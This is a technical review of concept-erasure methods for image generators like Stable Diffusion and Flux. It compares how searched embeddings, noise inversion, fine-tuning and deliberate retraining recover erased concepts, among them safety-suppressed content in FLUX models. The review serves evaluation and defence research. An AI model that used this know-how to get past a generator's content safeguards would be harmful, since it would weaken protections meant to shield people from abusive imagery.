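The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, three artists' styles and the ten kinds of object from the UCE paper. After each erasure, a program searched for a text embedding that made the edited model reproduce reference pictures of the target. The table shows how often a classifier then found the target, and how often it found each of the other twelve concepts when the prompt asked for it. The STEREO method trains against such searches.

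| Method | Target, plain prompts | Target, searched embeddings | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when tested with plain prompts, but embeddings found by search bring the target back in most images after UCE, ESD-x and RECE, nearly as often as the unedited model generates it (about 78%). The methods that resist the search do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

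RECE, which repeats UCE's edit on embeddings that bring the target back, does much better against a search restricted to actual words, which recovered the target in 7.2% of images after RECE, compared with 26.8% after UCE and 3.7% after STEREO. Repeating the edit a few times seems to remove many of the ways to recover the target with words, but to leave many for a search that can choose any vector.

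UCE's poor result is expected from its formula, because the fixed map it applies to text embeddings normally has an inverse. Applying that inverse to the embedding of "church" gives a vector from which the edited layers compute exactly the original keys and values for "church", although a search may only get close to this vector. The algebra and the experiments both give reason to believe that the knowledge is still there after UCE.

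The inference is less secure for the trained methods, because some of what the search finds may come from the reference pictures. The technique behind the search was invented to teach unedited models new objects from a few photographs. Running the same search on a model never trained on the target would be a useful control. Still, the search does not always succeed, as the results for gradient ascent show.

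The study isn't entirely independent, since its authors include developers of ESD, UCE and Task Vector. But ESD and UCE did badly, so their developers' involvement gives little reason to distrust those results.

### Partly formed images and added noise

Lu and colleagues also had the original model start a picture of the target and the edited model take over after 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. In another test, they added extra noise at every step, which lets the picture move further from its usual course. Neither test involves searching for a special input.

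| Method | Handed over after 5 steps | Handed over after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

UCE finishes the target in more than 40% of the images after five steps. STEREO almost never does after five steps, but does in 20% of the images after ten. A method that appears to destroy knowledge in one test can therefore appear closer to avoiding it in another.

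The partly formed image also carries information. Layout settles early, so much of a church may already be in place after ten steps, and even a model with little knowledge of churches might complete some of them. The figures include no baseline for how often that would happen. Gradient ascent's 3.2% can't serve as one, because that method also damages unrelated concepts and may be bad at completing images in general.

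The same problem is worse when the edited model fills in a masked part of a picture. The classifier found the target in 62–69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unedited model, but it scored the whole picture, only about a fifth of which had been masked. CLIP scores for the masked part alone, which are more informative, fell from 29.5 to 26.9 with UCE and to 22.7 with STEREO. Task Vector, which did well against searched embeddings, still completed a recognisable *Starry Night*.

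The rates for added noise come from generating 24 images per prompt and keeping the one that CLIP scored closest to the target. If a model drew the target in 1% of independent attempts, at least one of 24 attempts would succeed 21% of the time. UCE's rate with plain prompts was already 4.4%. This calculation is rough because failures probably cluster around certain concepts, but repeated attempts could account for much of the 21.9%. Individual cases are more interesting, since added noise brought back a church in models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO, where both kinds of search had failed.

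### Which routes need which access

How much residual knowledge matters depends on the user's access to the model. Most people can only type prompts. After an edit based on the target's name, they may still be able to retrieve the target with indirect prompts or with odd combinations of words found by a program. Some of these programs need access to the model's weights, but anyone can type the prompts they find.

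People who run a generator themselves, or use a service that accepts custom embeddings, can supply vectors that no sentence would produce. An edit fitted to a handful of phrases won't necessarily work on these vectors.

Image editing is a different and common route. When a user uploads a picture, its shapes and colours enter through the image features. An edit to W_k and W_v doesn't remove this information, so self-attention and other layers can still use it. Users who control the sampler can also supply intermediate states, such as the partly formed images in Lu and colleagues' test.

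Someone with the weights can do all of the above and also train the model further, which may bring a concept back. If the original generator is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, that person can also download the unedited version. Resistance to searches that need the weights is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what the model retains, or as protection when an operator releases only the edited model.

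### How results differ by kind of input

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the same edited models with prompts, embeddings and images. They erased ten broad classes, such as "airplane" and "dog", from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested Receler, which inserts small trained modules after the cross-attention layers and uses adversarial training.

For the image tests, a program ran the generation process backwards from a picture of the target to find noise that could have produced it. The edited model then started from that noise with an empty prompt. In both the embedding and image tests, the researchers ran the search once on the edited model and once on the unedited model. Someone without access to the edited weights would have to use the unedited model. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the target.

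| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Searched prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings found on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embeddings found on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise from a picture, found on the unedited model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise from a picture, found on the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

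When the search is for embeddings, access to the edited model more than doubles the rate for ESD and UCE. Receler's adversarial training protects very well against searched prompts, but only partly against embeddings found on the edited model and hardly at all against noise found on it. A good result against one kind of input is therefore poor evidence of protection against the others.

UCE's rates with noise are nearly the same whether or not the search had access to the edited model. We would expect this from an edit tied to the target's name. An empty prompt doesn't contain the name that triggers the substitution, so the edited model should behave much like the original.

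But a recovery rate of 95% doesn't mean 95% of the knowledge has survived. As Weng and colleagues acknowledge, noise computed from a picture already contains information about what the picture shows. Running a process backwards and then forwards may return something close to the starting picture even if the model has little knowledge of the subject. The test would measure knowledge better if it included pictures of things the original model had never learned.

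The plain-prompt rates are also much higher than the 1–4% in Lu and colleagues' study. The classes here are broader. Cars were especially hard to erase, and the detector still found them in 44–59% of images made with plain prompts. The two studies also used different detectors, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a run-time repair. At one generation step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the regions that respond to the target's name and replaces them with fresh noise. Against noise found on the edited model, IRECE lowered the recovery rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Like other run-time methods, it protects only a service whose operator controls the code.

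### Training against the search

Adversarial training, which AdvUnlearn uses, makes the search part of the erasure. Each search looks for an input that makes the edited model respond as the original model did to the target's name. The next update treats that input as another name to erase. Because the update changes the model, the search then has to start again.

STEREO first collects strong adversarial prompts, then performs the final erasure by fine-tuning the model against them, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). The collecting stage alternates between searching and erasing, so each new search has to find a way to produce the concept that earlier searches missed.

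In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO lowered recovery from searched embeddings to 6.3%, but the share of correct images of unrelated concepts fell to 52.8%. Adversarial inputs may lie close to embeddings used for other concepts, so each extra training target risks disturbing those embeddings. Across the seven methods, greater resistance nearly always came with more damage. With so few methods, though, this pattern could reflect their developers' design choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

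Four papers from 2026 report better combinations of robustness and preservation.

### HiRM: changing the text encoder

HiRM, the method of Lee and colleagues, leaves cross-attention and the rest of the denoising network alone. It changes only the first block of the CLIP text encoder, but judges the change by the output of the last block. For a prompt about the target, training minimises

(1/T) Σ ‖h_t − s_t‖²

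where T is the number of tokens, h_t is the encoder's final output for token t, and s_t is the output for a harmless substitute such as "painting". In another version, a random vector takes the place of s_t.

This split arises because early layers hold partial features that many concepts share, and later layers combine these features into a meaning. Setting the training goal in the early layers made erasure stronger but damaged other concepts more.

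A repetition of two of Lu and colleagues' tests compared HiRM with UCE and STEREO. In the first test, the models received images that the original model had worked on for five steps. The classifier then found the target in 9.4% of images from HiRM, 42.7% from UCE and 3.2% from STEREO. In the second test, which added noise, the figures were 7.0%, 21.9% and 1.1%. HiRM thus resisted both tests better than UCE but less well than STEREO. It also got 81.1% of unrelated concepts right, the highest score in the comparison.

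Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning those methods. HiRM's 81.1% is also slightly above the unedited model's rate of about 78% on the same thirteen concepts, which suggests that the setups differed a little.

HiRM leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network can still draw everything it could before. The 9.4% therefore can't mean that HiRM has destroyed the concept. More likely, the edited text encoder steers the unfinished picture towards something else. Someone with the code could restore the original CLIP encoder, which is public. The comparison also leaves out searched embeddings, the input that recovered the most in Lu and colleagues' study.

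HiRM may be more useful when combined with other methods. On Flux, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 41.1% of the time after ESD and 12.6% after ESD with HiRM. The CLIP score on everyday captions hardly changed. Adding HiRM to EraseAnything lowered the rate from 29.5% to 3.2%. Edits to the encoder seem to miss different prompts than edits to the denoiser.

### AEGIS: aiming at the centre of a concept

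Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that a single name describes a concept poorly. They compared the network's predictions for "nudity" and four related words. After ESD erased the concept, the predictions changed considerably for the closest synonym but little for the other three words.

AEGIS therefore searches for an embedding near the centre of the concept and uses it instead of the concept's name in ESD's reversed guidance. It also searches for adversarial prompts to train on, as AdvUnlearn does. Removing the search for a central embedding raised the success rate of one kind of prompt search on the nudity concept from 8.5% to 52.1%.

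To preserve other concepts, AEGIS tries to keep the new weights θ close to the original weights θ₀, without a list of things to preserve. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasing loss and g_r = θ − θ₀, which points away from the original weights. If the next training step would move the weights further in that direction, AEGIS changes the gradient to

g = g_e − ω (g_e · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

With ω = 1, this removes the whole part of the step that points directly away from the original weights. Training starts with ω = 0 so that erasure can begin, and raises ω later.

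Suppose g_e = (−2, 1) and g_r = (1, 0). A training step moves against the gradient, in the direction (2, −1), which takes the weights further from the original along the first axis. With ω = 1, the gradient becomes (0, 1), so the step moves only along the second axis and can still reduce the erasing loss.

After AEGIS erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, three kinds of prompt search recovered the style 36%, 12% and 10% of the time. With STEREO, they recovered it 48%, 30% and 24% of the time. FID on everyday captions rose from 16.7 to 17.3 with AEGIS and to 20.4 with STEREO. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the three searches succeeded against AEGIS more often, at 40%, 28% and 22%. All these tests use prompts, so they don't measure whether searches over embeddings or images would recover the style.

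### PARSE: expanding the erased subspace

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) presents PARSE, which edits the values in cross-attention. PARSE first finds the words that lead to the target. For every word in the text encoder's vocabulary, it records how the word changes the predicted noise compared with the empty prompt. Words that change the noise in nearly the same way as the target become candidates for erasure. A check on generated images then removes candidates that are merely related to the target, so that erasing "apple" doesn't also erase "fruit".

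Let the columns of R be perpendicular directions of length one that span the values to keep, and let E contain the directions to erase. PARSE computes

E′ = (I − R Rᵀ) E

P = I − E′ E′ᵀ

after making the columns of E′ perpendicular and of length one as well. Multiplying the values by P removes the erased directions and leaves everything in the span of R unchanged. The program then searches for an embedding that still brings the target back. If enough of that embedding's value lies outside both subspaces, PARSE adds the new direction to E′ and repeats the search, for up to five rounds.

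The list of words to keep has about 40,000 entries. The values in a layer come from embeddings with 768 dimensions, so they span at most 768 directions. Tens of thousands of words would normally fill that whole space, and the formula would then make E′ zero. The implementation presumably keeps only the main directions, and which ones it keeps determines what the edit actually protects.

After PARSE erased Van Gogh's style, searched embeddings recovered it 6.0% of the time, compared with 16.9% after STEREO and 76.6% after UCE. For garbage trucks, the figures were 8.6%, 9.8% and 92.1%. FID stayed within 0.2 points of the unedited model's in both cases.

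PARSE trains with the same general kind of embedding search used to test it, which favours the method. For Van Gogh, recovery was only 10.0% even without the extra rounds of search, so most of the improvement over UCE comes from the choice of directions. The extra rounds mattered far more for nudity, where they lowered recovery from 24.0% to 3.4%.

The main experiments include no tests with images or intermediate states. The method also needs 4.9 hours of one-time preparation on eight high-end GPUs, after which each edit takes about 11 minutes. Saha and colleagues add that single vocabulary words may describe compound concepts poorly.

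### VisualErase: changing what happens without text

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards destroying the model's knowledge of the target. It pairs each picture of the target with an edited copy that shows the same scene without it. For instance, a painting in Van Gogh's style is paired with a realistic image that has the same layout. The method adds noise to the original picture and trains the network to denoise it into the copy.

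With z for the compressed original, z′ for the compressed copy and ε for the noise, the noisy picture is

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise. If the network predicts the noise ε̂, its estimate of the clean picture is (z_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t. Setting that estimate equal to z′ gives the prediction to train towards:

ε̂ = (z_t − α_t z′) / σ_t

If one entry has z = 1, z′ = 0, ε = 0.5, α_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6, its noisy value is 1.1. An ordinary model should predict 0.5, which gives back z = 1. VisualErase trains the network to predict about 1.83, which gives z′ = 0 instead.

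The network learns this prediction with both the picture's prompt and an empty one. A third term makes it treat the edited copies as the original model did.

Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase with six searches for prompts or embeddings and one search that uses no text. None of the seven recovered Van Gogh's style after VisualErase, but the text-free search recovered it in 46% of cases after STEREO, 72% after RECE and 76% with the unedited model. VisualErase raised FID only from 14.0 to 14.7, and training took 14 minutes. When the target was a singer's face, the text-free search succeeded in 6% of cases after VisualErase and 94% after STEREO.

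Training with the empty prompt accounts for most of the improvement. The text-free search still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time after training with only the pictures' prompts, compared with 2% after training with only the empty prompt.

They also varied which weights the training could change while keeping the objective the same. This comparison is the most direct evidence of how much editing cross-attention can achieve.

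| Weights that training could change | Recovered by a prompt search | Recovered without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All of cross-attention | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Both kinds of attention | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

Even with an objective designed to remove the visual knowledge, changing only W_k and W_v left nearly half of the images recoverable without text and damaged general quality the most. Also changing cross-attention's query and output matrices closed most of this gap. The query matrix acts on image features and the output matrix acts on what cross-attention passes back to them, so both can change how the network processes an image.

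Each rate comes from 50 cases, so a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The text-free search and VisualErase have the same lead author, although the search existed as a separate method and VisualErase's training didn't use its results. Someone else could design a search specifically against VisualErase and find more surviving knowledge.

### Is the trade-off still there?

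All four methods seem to weaken the link between robustness and damage. The best evidence comes from experiments within a single paper that change one component of the method. In VisualErase, adding the term for the edited copies lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, while recovery without text stayed at zero. In AEGIS, removing the gradient correction raised the success rate of prompt searches for the nudity concept from 8.5% to 26.2%, and raised FID from 17.4 to 19.8. At least some of the damage in earlier methods was therefore avoidable.

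Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Three of the four papers tested STEREO on Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with these results:

| Paper | Searched prompts, STEREO / new method | Searched embeddings, STEREO / new method | FID, unedited / STEREO / new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 30% / 12% | – | 16.7 / 20.4 / 17.3 |
| PARSE | 0% / 0% | 16.9% / 6.0% | 14.2 / 16.3 / 14.3 |
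| VisualErase | 0% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 14.0 / 15.8 / 14.7 |

All three papers use the same published prompt search, but STEREO's score against it differs by 30 points between papers, more than the 18 points by which AEGIS beats STEREO. In each paper, the new method does at least as well as STEREO on every measure, which is usual when researchers choose the tests and run their competitors' methods themselves.

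FID may also understate the damage. STEREO raised FID by only about two points in the PARSE and VisualErase papers, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it got only 52.8% of unrelated concepts right. The runs may have differed, but a small rise in FID can't rule out serious damage to particular concepts. HiRM is the only one of the four methods with a published score on Lu and colleagues' measure.

Concepts close to the erased one need separate tests, since erasure harmed them most in prompt benchmarks. Saha and colleagues show that their model can still draw a tow truck after they erase garbage trucks, and they report better scores than other methods on a broad set of words to keep. But most of those words are only loosely related to the erased concept. A stricter test would measure both robustness and damage to neighbouring concepts on the same edited model, using searches chosen by someone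 other than the method's developers.

The choice of generator is another limitation. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the generators on which researchers have tested each method. For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, it lists only the first generation of Stable Diffusion. AEGIS adds the second generation, and HiRM adds Flux. PARSE and VisualErase report their main results on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

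Some conflict between erasing a concept and preserving its neighbours may be unavoidable. A church consists largely of walls, towers and arched windows, which the model also needs for castles and town halls. If the model can still draw these parts and arrange them freely, a detailed enough input might get it to assemble a church. Lu and colleagues similarly ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch. Without an agreed answer, evaluators may disagree about whether a picture shows residual knowledge or a neighbouring concept that was rightly preserved.

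## Whether erasure lasts when a model is changed again

People who download a generator often change it by fine-tuning it on their own pictures, adding adapters that others have trained, merging it with other models or erasing more concepts. An erasure that worked at release may stop working after these changes, so testers also need to check the altered model.

### Fine-tuning on other subjects

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. They then fine-tuned the edited models on small sets of pictures that didn't show the erased concepts and weren't chosen to undo the erasure. For example, they trained the model on ten celebrities after erasing 100 others, and on subjects such as trout, bees and roses after erasing cars, ships and birds. They call the return of an erased concept after such fine-tuning "concept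 resurgence".

The four methods that are new here all work by training. SDD teaches the model to treat the target's name like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff does something similar through a two-level optimisation. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the target, then train those. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concepts before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects |
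|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed several of the trained erasures. SalUn's result for objects means little because it had hardly erased them. MACE, which combines training with a formula, kept the objects erased but lost much of its effect on celebrities. UCE's erasures barely changed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuning raised the rate for celebrities from 29.1% to 92.9% after erasure with ESD, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% after erasure with UCE.

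The celebrity test may exaggerate how easily a concept returns after unrelated training. ESD also damages the likenesses of people it wasn't meant to erase, so training on ten other celebrities may repair the general link between names and faces. But this can't explain why erased objects return, since trout and roses have little in common with cars and ships.

UCE's stability is surprising but compatible with the finding that searches recovered the target in most images when a UCE-edited model was not changed again. A search measures whether some input can still make the model draw the target, while this experiment measures whether ordinary training restores the link from the target's name to the target. Training on pictures of other people does little to change what UCE has linked that name to.

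Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE lasts because it maps the target directly to a broader concept, such as "a celebrity". Training only the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits, left the erased celebrities just as rare as training the whole model did, so fine-tuning had not simply missed those layers. Stability is useful only if the erasure worked in the first place, and it had not worked on a set of prompts for violent and hateful content, where UCE's rate of producing such content was 64.9% before fine-tuning and 67.0% after.

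Fine-tuning sometimes caused an erased object to appear when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane". This happened in at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts with any of the seven methods.

### A mathematical explanation and its limits

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a matrix W. They represent a concept by a set of directions C, and count it as erased when the model's prediction has no component in C. They then derive a lower bound on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in C:

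‖gradient in C‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

Here 1 − α_t is the noise level at step t, and γ measures how much the fine-tuning gradients overlap with C. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

But a change to the weights in C doesn't necessarily bring the concept back. For example, the noisy value in a single erased direction might be 0.8z + 0.6ε, where z comes from the picture and ε from the noise. After erasure, the weight for this direction is 0. If the fine-tuning pictures contain nothing in this direction, z is always 0 and the noisy value is 0.6ε. Training then moves the weight from 0 towards 1/0.6, or about 1.67, at which the model predicts the noise perfectly. The concept is still absent because the model now treats everything in this direction as noise and removes it.

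The simplified model also leaves out the prompt, although many erasure methods work by changing the response to a concept's name. It shows why fine-tuning can disturb the erased directions, but the evidence that concepts return comes from the experiments.

### Training on the erased concept itself

In *Erased or Dormant*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested how easily someone could deliberately restore an erased concept. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the edited models in two ways. The first used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The second reversed ESD's objective, so that the erased object's name steered the image towards that object again. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object.

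| Erased with | Unedited model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Restoring one of the objects took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card, so neither method offers much protection against someone who has the weights and wants to restore the concept.

Liu and Zhang also conclude that the erased models had kept the knowledge and only suppressed it. Their experiments are weaker evidence for this because, as with embedding searches, some of the ability that DreamBooth recovered may come from the new training pictures.

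The formula for the reversed objective appears to take its training signal from the original model, although the text describes it as coming from the erased one. The formula is more plausible for ESD, because an ESD model's own response to the target's name points away from the target, and amplifying that response would strengthen the erasure. If the original model did supply the signal, the edited model may simply have copied it.

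The results for artists' styles are even harder to interpret. After erasure with ESD and retraining with DreamBooth, the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the unedited model. The retrained model is unlikely to imitate Caravaggio four times as well as the original did, so the score probably reflects something other than a return of the style.

### ARCE on a fine-tuned Flux

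The evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* reports a different pattern on Flux, where erased concepts did not reliably return after fine-tuning, whether they had been erased with ARCE or with the comparison methods. The fine-tuning data included celebrities, cartoon characters and garbage trucks.

The paper gives numbers only for ARCE. Evaluators found the erased concept in 19.4% of results after fine-tuning, compared with 20% on the same categories before. The test covered ten concepts, eight of them fictional characters.

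However, ARCE's erasure isn't in the weights that fine-tuning changes. The researchers fine-tuned Flux and then added the extra key and value they had already trained for the original model. The test shows that these still work on the altered model, so an operator can update a generator without training them again. It doesn't show that an erasure stored in Flux's weights would survive. The results for the other methods would be better evidence of that, but the paper describes them only in words.

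### One hundred erasures in a row

Erasing more concepts later also changes an already edited model. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing each with "person".

They explain the accumulating damage with the same algebra as for a single closed-form edit. An edit for one target changes the value matrix by a product of two vectors, a_i b_iᵀ. For a text embedding x, it therefore moves the value in the direction a_i by an amount b_i · x. After all the edits, the squared length of the total movement is

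Σ_i Σ_j (b_i · x) (a_i · a_j) (b_j · x)

Suppose each of 100 edits moves the value of an unrelated word by 0.01. The movements add up to 1 if they all point in the same direction, but only to 0.1 if they are perpendicular to one another.

The shared replacement is a second source of damage. Each edit maps its target to the current output for "person", so if earlier edits have distorted that output, later targets will be distorted too.

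CEASE, by Wu and colleagues, addresses both problems. It requires every edit to leave the embedding of "person" unchanged. When it detects interference, it also removes from the new edit the main directions in which earlier edits moved the values. It builds on SPEED, which already keeps changes to the preserve set close to zero.

For the table, a vision-language model was asked to name the person in each image. FID measures how far a model's images for everyday captions are from the unedited model's, so the unedited model scores 0. Sculpting Memory is a training method designed for successive requests.

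| Method | Erased people recognised | Preserved people recognised | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 47.5 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

UCE and RECE erased the celebrities by ruining the model. In the example pictures, both produced black or noisy images even for an everyday scene. SPEED was much better at preserving other people, but it also damaged everyday images. Testers need to check both preserved celebrities and everyday captions, because Sculpting Memory did nearly as well as CEASE on everyday captions but could generate hardly any of the preserved celebrities.

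UCE's collapse seems to come largely from making the edits in sequence. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a single UCE edit to erase 100 celebrities left most images of other people recognisable. The sequential and single-edit tests used different settings and recognisers, so the size of the gap between their results is uncertain.

Protecting "person" accounts for most of CEASE's improvement over SPEED. Used alone, this protection lowered FID from 107.2 to 48.6, while separating the directions of the edits lowered FID to 59.7 when used alone. Using both lowered it to 46.2.

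The measure of accumulated change is less useful for comparing methods. On everyday captions, UCE ended with a slightly lower score than CEASE but produced far worse images. This may be because the measure covers only the values, while UCE normally edits the keys too. Wu and colleagues themselves warn against using the measure to rank methods.

CEASE also erases somewhat less than SPEED. With 100 objects and characters, it left 11.8% of the targets recognisable, compared with 5.7% for SPEED. For styles, the CLIP score fell by about 4.9 points for erased artists and 2.5 for preserved ones, so the edit was not very selective. All the tests used versions of Stable Diffusion, and none combined repeated erasure with ordinary fine-tuning.

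### Edits in the weights and removable components

An edit to the weights is part of every copy of the model, but a removable component, such as ARCE's extra token or a filter on the finished image, works only while the person running the model keeps it.

In a hosted service, users can reach neither the weights nor the code, so they can't remove either kind of protection. A separate component then has the advantage that the operator can replace it quickly, switch it off if it causes problems, or add it to the next version of the model. Resurgence is still possible if customers can fine-tune the model on their own pictures, so the operator needs to test the tuned versions as well.

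When a model can be downloaded, a removable component protects mainly people who are content to leave it on. Editing the weights also protects users who never install the component or who lose it when they move the model to other software. But these users may accidentally undo a trained erasure by fine-tuning the model, and someone who wants the concept back can retrain the model on it or use the unedited weights, if those are public.

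Kumar and colleagues designed BLOCK to be harder to remove than an attached module, which can be deleted to restore the original generator. BLOCK replaces a layer that the generator needs, so deleting it would leave the model unable to read prompts. They describe the erasure as permanent even for someone with full access to the weights. That claim is too strong for Flux and the other public models they tested, because anyone can copy the original layer back from the unedited version. It is also unclear from the design alone whether the erasure would survive fine-tuning.

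### What a released model documents

At least one developer reports suppressing concepts in the weights of a generator it has released. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the model card for a downloadable generator with 32 billion parameters, describes several rounds of fine-tuning after the main training. The fine-tuning was meant to prevent sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent by "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". NVIDIA's page about an earlier Flux model, *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, has nearly the same wording.

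This fits the definition of concept erasure, but the card doesn't name a method or identify which weights changed, so it doesn't show whether the company used any of the techniques from the research literature. The company also filtered the training data. The licence requires anyone running the downloadable model to use filters or review images manually, and the company runs its own filters on its hosted service.

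Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives results for five models in the FLUX.2 family. An outside firm, Cinder, tested them with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and people judged the images. The measures taken after the main training reduced violations by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The judges also noted how a model avoided a violation, including by forms of substitution such as ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it.

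Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or added adapters. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, but reports no experiment to support this. It also points out that nobody can withdraw every copy of a downloadable model if a weakness is found later.

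Such modifications are already common. The FLUX.2-dev page lists 65 adapters, 26 fine-tuned versions and one merged model. Black Forest Labs' newer FLUX 3 Image Klein also supports fine-tuning with adapters, according to the kv.by news report *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*. In the report, the company says only that the model went through internal misuse tests and an independent safety evaluation before release.
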